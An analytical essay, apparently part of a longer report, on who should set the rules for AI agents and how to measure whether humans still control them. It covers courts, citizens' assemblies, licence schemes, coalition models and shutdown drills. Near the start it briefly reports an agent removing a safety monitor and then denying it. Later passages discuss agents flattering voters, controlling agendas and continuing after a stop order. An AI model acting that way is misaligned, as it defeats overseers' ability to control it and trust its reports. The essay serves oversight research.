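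OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes the Spec, its public rules for model behaviour. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI has also changed the Spec in response to public criticism. OpenAI's best argument for detailed public rules is that people can then tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or the result of a policy they disagree with. The company also doesn't want models to disobey people whenever the models think society would benefit, because OpenAI would then be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them.

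Both arguments are good reasons to publish a ranking, but they don't show that OpenAI should have the final say over it. Writing the rules also doesn't guarantee that agents follow them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

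### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Companies also limit the use of their models through contracts. In 2026 this brought Anthropic into conflict with the American government.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute based on the appeal court's opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude to run lethal autonomous weapons or to put Americans under mass surveillance. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

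Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight two cases.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked one designation |
| 8 April | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the other |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Struck down the first designation |
| 25 September | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second by two votes to one |

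The government's best argument is that Americans can vote out a president and the members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon, but not Anthropic's executives. A supplier that can rule out lawful military operations helps set defence policy without being elected to do so. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Pentagon officials doubted that the software would keep working if the company disapproved of a mission. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

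The appeal court accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In the court's view, Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever.

Anthropic's best argument is that it stated its limits openly and the government was free to buy from someone else. Companies ordinarily choose what they sell and on what terms. A promise to use AI only lawfully also protects people less when the law is out of date. Laws written for human analysts, for instance, may permit far more surveillance once an agent can read everything the analysts had no time for.

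In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her finding that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which it would be unlikely to do with a company it suspected of sabotage. The appeal court, reviewing the other designation, found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

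On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

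The courts have ruled on procurement law and free speech, but not on who ought to set the limits. The answer depends largely on whether the government has an alternative. If one supplier refuses, the government can turn to rivals that sell something comparable, but if every leading developer imposes the same limit, their refusal is close to a veto. The designation creates the opposite danger, because if the government can blacklist a company for refusing, all companies may soon stop refusing.

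Congress did not vote on Anthropic's terms or Hegseth's contract language. A statute on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers, and voters could vote out the legislators who passed it. Until Congress passes one, letting companies decline such work seems the safer rule, provided the government can then buy from other suppliers.

### Legislation and citizens' assemblies

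Legislation is the most powerful way for citizens to change what agents do. It applies to every developer, courts can enforce it, and developers already train models to take account of it. Under OpenAI's root rules, models must not violate applicable laws, so a new statute should in principle override any deployer's instructions. But OpenAI decides how to train the model to interpret the statute. A general election is also an imprecise way to choose between two rules for shopping agents, because most voters will decide on taxes or health care.

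A citizens' assembly can look at one question in depth. Organisers invite people at random, then draw lots among those who accept so that the group matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations.

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a judge who chaired it, recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law. Parliament put the constitutional question to a referendum in 2018, and 66% voted for change. France's climate convention of 150 citizens had less success. The president promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but he rejected some and parliament weakened others. Both assemblies could only advise, and the Irish one had more effect because politicians followed it with a binding public vote.

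Belgium tried the method on AI in 2024, when 60 randomly chosen residents spent three weekends on the subject and sent their recommendations to Belgian and European leaders. The process produced no specific rules for agents.

### How much power citizens really get

Developers that consult the public often describe it as democracy. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale, the Democracy Levels, to show how much power these developers actually give up. The scale is modelled partly on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. It could be applied, for example, when a developer has to decide whether its shopping agent may favour products that earn the company a commission.

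| Level | What happens to the commission rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Citizens give advice, and the company interprets it |
| 2 | Citizens write the rule, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Citizens write the rule, and the company can't veto it if it is feasible |
| 4 | A binding process like this starts automatically, for instance before each major release |
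| 5 | Citizens' institutions also decide when and how such processes take place |

A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding a company to the decision of a badly informed or unrepresentative group. They therefore assess, separately from the level, the quality of the process, whether the company can carry out the result, and whether the public trusts it.

The scale also applies to one kind of decision at a time. A company could reach Level 3 on how chatty its agent is and stay at Level 0 on whether to sell the agent to the police. Anyone using the scale should therefore ask which decisions the company has kept for itself and who could force it to keep its promise, since a Level 3 commitment that the board can cancel next month is closer to Level 2.

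Several developers have tried consulting the public. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), about 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic merged duplicates, reworded the principles and trained a research model on them. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the resulting principles to train a model it released.

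| Exercise | Who took part | What changed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | A research model, and one clause in a released model | 1 |
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Meta received their opinions; no specific rule is traceable to them | 1 |
| OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec, 2025 | Just over 1,000 people in several countries | OpenAI revised parts of the Spec and turned down other suggestions | 1 |
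| Belgian panel on AI, 2024 | 60 residents chosen by lot | Recommendations to political leaders | 1 |
| Irish assembly and referendum, 2016–2018 | 99 citizens and a chair, then about 2.1 million voters | The constitution, and then the law | 1, then a binding vote |

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic methods. Google DeepMind's STELA project held discussions with communities that AI research tends to overlook. Both were mainly research into how to consult people.

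All the exercises on AI were advisory. A company that asks a thousand people for advice but keeps the right to ignore it is doing market research as much as democracy. Anthropic's exercise had the clearest effect on a product, but that effect was limited to one clause. Such exercises can still be useful, because a company may learn that its rules offend people it had never thought about.

### Paying to start or stop an agent

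Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a way for affected people to control an agent directly and repeatedly. The agent can run only with a licence for a limited amount of computing power. Before each licence period, people who benefit from the agent can pay to authorise it, and people it harms can pay to halt it. If the supporters win by a large enough margin, the system issues a signed licence that the computer chips check. Otherwise, the agent stops without anyone having to enforce an order.

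Counting dollars would let rich people decide, so the scheme uses quadratic funding. It takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the total:

support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their contributions add up to 100, and squaring that sum gives a support of 10,000. One person would have to give $10,000 to match them. In an example from the paper, five supporters who give 4 units each count for 100, while an objector who gives 36 counts for 36. The objector loses by 64 despite giving more than the five supporters combined.

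An agent needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue. With a starting margin of 50 and a halting margin of 20, the agent in this example would start, and would stop later if its lead fell below 20. The gap between the two margins prevents it from switching on and off with every small change in opinion. The agent also needs a minimum level of support, so a handful of enthusiasts can't authorise it while everyone else ignores it. An outside safety body sets a ceiling on its computing power that no amount of support can raise.

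The formula assumes that each contributor is a different person. Someone who puts $100 into one account gets support of 100. If they instead put $1 into each of 100 false accounts, they get 10,000, the same as 100 real people giving $1 each. Reaching 10,000 through one account would take $10,000. With $2 in each false account, they get 20,000, twice the real people's support. Splitting money equally among n accounts multiplies its influence by n, so a rule designed to limit the influence of wealth rewards fraud. Chandra and colleagues assume that identities are verified and leave the verification to other systems. Even with verified identities, a company could pay 100 real people to contribute on its behalf.

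Wealthier contributors still have more influence, even when everyone is honest. If 100 supporters give $4 each, they count for 40,000, while 150 objectors giving $1 each count for 22,500. The smaller group would lose an ordinary vote but wins here because its members can afford more. Giving everyone the same number of credits instead of using money would be fairer and would remove most of this advantage.

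A more basic problem is that people have to pay to stop something that harms them. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an agent may not have the money, and shoppers who overpay by 40 cents won't know there is anything to stop. The agent might also try to influence its own electorate, for example by flattering users before a vote. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem.

The scheme covers only agents with a definable community, reversible effects and verifiable results, and it excludes catastrophic risks. A housing cooperative's maintenance agent might suit it well, but a hiring agent used nationwide would not, because most of the people it affects don't know in advance that it will affect them.

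### Agents that read changing norms

Even rules that citizens wrote would leave gaps. Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise the idea of regulatory markets, argues with her co-authors that no set of instructions can cover every situation an agent will meet. People fill such gaps by noticing what their community approves of and penalises, and by looking to bodies such as courts when they disagree. Hadfield and her co-authors want agents to have the same ability, which they call normative competence. An agent would have to predict how the relevant institutions would judge an action, and adjust when the public changes the rules.

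Suppose a retailer tells an agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and reputation. A local politician then writes to urge the agent to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. An agent that simply ranks suppliers might count the letter as damage to the supplier's reputation, but a competent buyer would recognise an abuse of office and ignore it. The buyer might reasonably drop a supplier that a court had found to have cheated the tax authority, but should be more careful with an accusation on social media.

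Hadfield and her co-authors also want agents to help enforce norms by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. Societies rely on this kind of everyday pressure, and dishonest firms would face less of it if agents replaced human buyers but dealt with firms regardless of their conduct.

Agents could enforce the wrong norm, or enforce the right one too harshly. A campaign run from false accounts can look like public opinion, and some real public opinion is cruel to minorities. If the agents of 10,000 retailers dropped a supplier within an hour of a false rumour, the supplier could go bankrupt before anyone checked. Human buyers would hear the rumour at different times, and some would doubt it. Hadfield and her co-authors recognise that agents need authoritative institutions to consult, and that those institutions would have to work as fast as the agents do. Until such institutions exist,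 agents should leave punishment to people except where a court or regulator has already ruled.

Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, are more wary of building fast digital institutions. They regard algorithms as institutions already, because algorithms set rules for how people interact and who gets what. A marketplace's ranking software, for example, determines which shops customers see. Agents follow such rules and create new ones. Almeida and colleagues fear that using more software to identify, license and monitor agents would leave people with less and less to decide.

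Almeida and colleagues propose that people define and record each agent's objectives and lead the audits, and that many local bodies try out their own arrangements instead of leaving everything to one central authority. Recorded objectives would help a court trace responsibility. But they would have been little use against the pricing agents that kept prices high, because those agents had an ordinary instruction to maximise long-run profit. Almeida and colleagues also don't explain how human auditors would keep up with the agents. Auditors who can check only a sample will still need software to check the rest.

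### Turnout, capture, expertise and speed

Few people take part in most democratic exercises, and those who do are unusual. If organisers invite 20,000 people and 3% accept, they draw 100 members from the 600 who were interested enough to say yes. Quotas can correct for age and region but not for interest in AI. Deliberation also favours people who know the right vocabulary and style of argument, according to work introduced in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026). Paying members for their time, providing childcare and using trained facilitators all help. Even an imperfect panel of 100 citizens chosen by lot resembles the public far more than the alternative, a few dozen OpenAI employees.

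Low turnout does more damage to schemes like Resourced Authority, where people who don't contribute have no influence. A firm's customers are easy to reach and have a reason to keep its agent running, while the people the agent harms may be scattered and unaware of each other.

Lobbyists find it hard to influence an assembly in advance, because nobody knows who will be in it, but they can lobby the organisers instead. Whoever picks the question and the expert witnesses can strongly influence the answer, and a company that pays for an exercise about its own product usually picks both. An independent public body should choose the question and the witnesses, and the company should give evidence like everyone else. Assembly members don't face re-election, which frees them from donors but leaves voters unable to punish them for a bad decision. That is a good reason to let parliament overrule them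 in public and to require it to explain why.

The objection about expertise applies to technical questions more than to choices between values. Most citizens can't tell whether a training method works, and nobody should ask them to. OpenAI itself argues that intelligence alone doesn't settle how to trade off competing values. Specialists can estimate how many fraudulent orders a rule would stop and how many honest ones it would delay, and citizens can then decide whether stopping the fraud justifies the delay.

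Speed is the hardest problem. OpenAI usually aims to keep the Spec no more than three months ahead of how its models behave, while an assembly can take a year from the first invitation to the final report. By then the company may have released several new models. Citizens would do better to settle lasting principles, such as whether an agent may ever take a commission its user doesn't know about, and leave the detailed wording to others.

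For urgent changes, a law could let a developer tighten a rule at once, but the change would lapse after 90 days unless a standing citizens' panel approved it. To loosen a rule that protects outsiders, such as the one on side effects, the developer would need the panel's approval first, even in urgent cases. Some useful changes would arrive a few weeks late, but such a short delay is acceptable when the people at risk have no other say.

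## Testing whether people are still in control

A citizens' panel could keep its legal power to reject a developer's rules and still control very little, if an AI system wrote every option it saw or if its members approved whatever they were given. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research institute, propose a way to measure this kind of loss of control. They want to detect gradual disempowerment before people lose the means to reverse it.

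### Counting who can decide

The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a five-member board that decides by majority, any group of three or more is decisive, which makes 16 decisive coalitions. Only the ten groups of three are minimal, because a group of four or five could lose a member and still have a majority.

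Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI can reduce human influence: fewer people decide, AI systems gain a say in decisions, or AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

Suppose the board replaces its human members with AI members one at a time.

| AI members | Minimal coalitions of humans only | Mixed | AI only |
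|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, no decision passes without a human vote, and the three humans can outvote both machines if they agree. With three, the AI members can pass a decision without either human, and the two humans can no longer pass one on their own. The board always has ten minimal coalitions of three, so the change shows only in who belongs to them. The average number of humans in a minimal coalition would hide it, because that average falls by 0.6 with every replacement, including the third.

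Coalition size matters when people leave and nobody replaces them. If two members of an all-human board resigned, decisions that used to require three people could require only two.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Each member has a veto, and nobody outside the coalition has any influence. This can happen without AI. Social choice theorists call a coalition of one a dictator, as in *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), and a committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, made up of all its members. Whether the number of coalitions is alarming therefore depends on who is in them.

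Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has already given an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI as a "digital independent member", and its *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members, with the prime minister as chair. If a decision needs five votes, the board has 56 minimal coalitions, meaning groups of exactly five members. SKAI belongs to 35 of them, as does every other member, and none consists of AI alone. But the fund built SKAI to analyse regulations and the board's decisions since 2008, so it may influence the seven people more through its analysis than through its vote. Anyone who can change SKAI's instructions could also gain control of its vote, which the list of members wouldn't show.

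An AI system that has no vote can still influence the result by controlling the agenda. Suppose three directors choose between suppliers A, B and C by majority vote. Two suppliers compete in the first round, the winner faces the third in the second round, and an AI assistant decides the order. One director ranks the suppliers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. A majority therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the directors vote for what they prefer in each round, the supplier left out of the first round always wins. The assistant can therefore make any supplier win, even though every minimal coalition consists only of humans.

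In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people never learn about the options an AI system leaves out.

### Minimal coalitions in coding agents

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. For each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading stored passwords, they worked out the minimal coalition, the smallest group that could bring it about. The table shows some of the settings they tested.

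| Agent and setting | Possible outcomes | Agent alone | Agent and user | Agent and AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 |
| Codex, automatic approval | 597 | 318 | 0 | 279 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenCode, build or plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |

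Codex's "full access" setting adds only two outcomes to those the agent can achieve, and mainly removes the user from 279 others. Automatic approval keeps two participants in those 279 cases but replaces the person with a machine, so a company that counted only the number of approvals would see no difference. OpenCode's planning mode restricts ordinary file editing, but the agent can still use other routes to achieve everything it could in normal mode.

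These counts cover what is possible, not how often it happens. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they count every reviewer equally, however careless.

### People who approve everything

The RAND measures have the same weakness. Suppose a board has three humans and two AI members, and one of the humans always votes with the AI members. Those three have a majority, so the other two humans can never outvote them. The coalition table still shows that no decision passes without a human's vote.

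Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some idea of how often people might approve an agent's actions without checking them. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

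An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product, but neither point easily explains a gap of 75 percentage points between the testers and the check. For routine commands, there is a strong case for replacing human approval with an automated check. People then keep control only if they can set and change the rules the check applies. Anthropic lets customers add rules or turn the check off.

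Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. A likely reason for the difference is that people stop reading requests when they get too many, an effect that *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models. Asking people about a few plans instead of hundreds of commands looks like a better use of their time, although *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a plan can't catch a later error in the details.

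### Checking whether approval means anything

The simplest check is the override rate, the share of an agent's proposals that people reject or change. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the current version of Singapore's guidance, advises firms to track this rate and how long reviewers take. A low rate or very quick reviews may indicate rubber-stamping.

But a high override rate isn't necessarily good, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 30 are bad. One reviewer rejects exactly those 30, while another rejects 30 at random and catches about one bad proposal. Both have an override rate of 3%, and telling them apart would require planting errors or reviewing the cases again. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if approval is a formality, the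 agent's real level of autonomy is higher than the firm's policy states. A regulator could then hold the firm to the rules for that higher level.

Override rates also leave out people who let an agent run and step in when something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that users give it more freedom as they gain experience, but it calls the increase in interruptions modest. Firms should count interruptions as well as rejections.

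To detect agenda control, an organisation has to record who drafted the options and which ones they discarded. For one decision in ten, chosen at random, people could write their own options before seeing the agent's. The order matters because of anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as a tendency to agree with a system's answer when it comes before one's own. If a board went a year without choosing anything that only people had suggested, someone would have to read the rejected options to tell whether the agents were excellent at drafting or the members had stopped looking for alternatives.

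The last check is how often people manage to reverse an agent's decision. Suppose agents wrongly refuse a benefit to 1,000 people, of whom 50 appeal and 40 win. The appeals have an 80% success rate but correct only 4% of the errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not appeal because they don't know how or fear the consequences, and calls for proof that a different person re-examines each case. A reversal should count as successful only when the money has arrived, and an office should also check whether the agent repeats the mistake.

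### How many people a decision should need

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. They would set the level separately for each field, according to what makes decisions there legitimate and reversible. Three possible rules would work as follows for a board that decides by simple majority.

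| Possible rule | Most AI members on a board of 5 | Most AI members on a board of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Every decisive coalition includes a human | 2 | 4 |
| Humans are the majority of every decisive coalition | 1 | 2 |
| Only humans vote | 0 | 0 |

Requiring one human is a weak safeguard, since the AI members then need only one person who always agrees with them. How well limits work also depends on the voting rule. If a board of five needed four votes to act, three AI members couldn't decide alone, but two could block anything the humans wanted, including their own removal. People therefore need to be able to act without the AI members' consent as well as to stop them. The simplest solution is to bar AI members from voting on their own powers or removal. Another is to let somebody outside the board appoint its members, as at Samruk-Kazyna, where the government is the sole shareholder and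 elects the directors.

There is a good case against such minimums. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Many of these human seats would be hard to defend on accuracy alone, but they also preserve people's ability to change course, which a test of accuracy doesn't measure. That benefit disappears if the people in the seats have no time to think, so minimums make most sense for a few important decisions. An electricity grid would fail if every adjustment needed a human vote, but people can reasonably decide what limits its agents work within.

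### What firms report

Hardly anyone publishes the figures these checks would need. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, note that comparable worldwide data on the tasks firms delegate to AI and on human overrides do not yet exist. Surveys give a rougher picture:

- In July 2025, 43% of 603 business and technology leaders trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work, according to Fortune (2025).
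- PYMNTS (2026) reports that the share of chief product officers who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November.
- Nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries said agents played some part in their organisation's decisions, but only 66% trusted them, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026).
- In a survey of data chiefs, 72% would approve an agent's critical decisions even when they couldn't review the reasoning, according to Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*

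These surveys questioned different groups, so they don't form a trend. Companies that sell automation or AI software paid for the first and third. The fall of 35 points in three months may partly reflect how people understood the question. The answer from data chiefs is the most worrying, because these executives would count as decision-makers in any formal description of their firms.

### A day without agents

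Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why they might fail: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might lack the skills to take over, and removing systems from so many decisions would be costly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models would affect human decisions, but organisations can learn a good deal before those are ready by switching their agents off for a day.

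Suppose a city's benefits office uses agents to settle 600 claims a day. Its staff could settle 120 without them, and 90 of the daily claims are urgent, for instance because a family faces eviction. A drill could run like this:

1. Managers list the work that can't wait and name the person who can order the stop, with a deputy. Staff know the month of the drill but not the day.
2. At 9 a.m. that person withdraws every agent's mandate, including those of sub-agents and suppliers' agents. An outside observer watches for any agent that carries on.
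3. Staff take over the open cases. The observer times how long it takes until somebody competent is in charge, and records what information reached them and what happened in the meantime. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes similar measures for handovers.
4. Staff decide the urgent claims without AI summaries or rankings. The observer slips in a few invented claims with known answers.
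5. Staff reverse one wrong decision that an agent made the week before, and follow it through until the claimant is paid.
6. The next morning, managers restore only the permissions they are willing to approve again.

The office can work slowly and still pass. If staff settle all 90 urgent claims and 30 others, 480 will wait overnight, and agents that can handle an extra 120 a day will clear them in four days. The office fails if an agent keeps acting after the stop, if nobody can tell which payments are half finished, if an urgent claim misses its deadline, or if staff get the invented claims wrong. It also fails if the manager needs the software supplier's permission to stop the agents. With 150 urgent claims a day, the office would need more staff to pass, however good its current staff were.

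A one-day drill won't test work done only once a year, and hospitals and power grids can't safely pause all their agents at once. They could test one ward or control room at a time, with the agents ready to resume. An office that fails should have to pass a second drill before it gives its agents any new powers.
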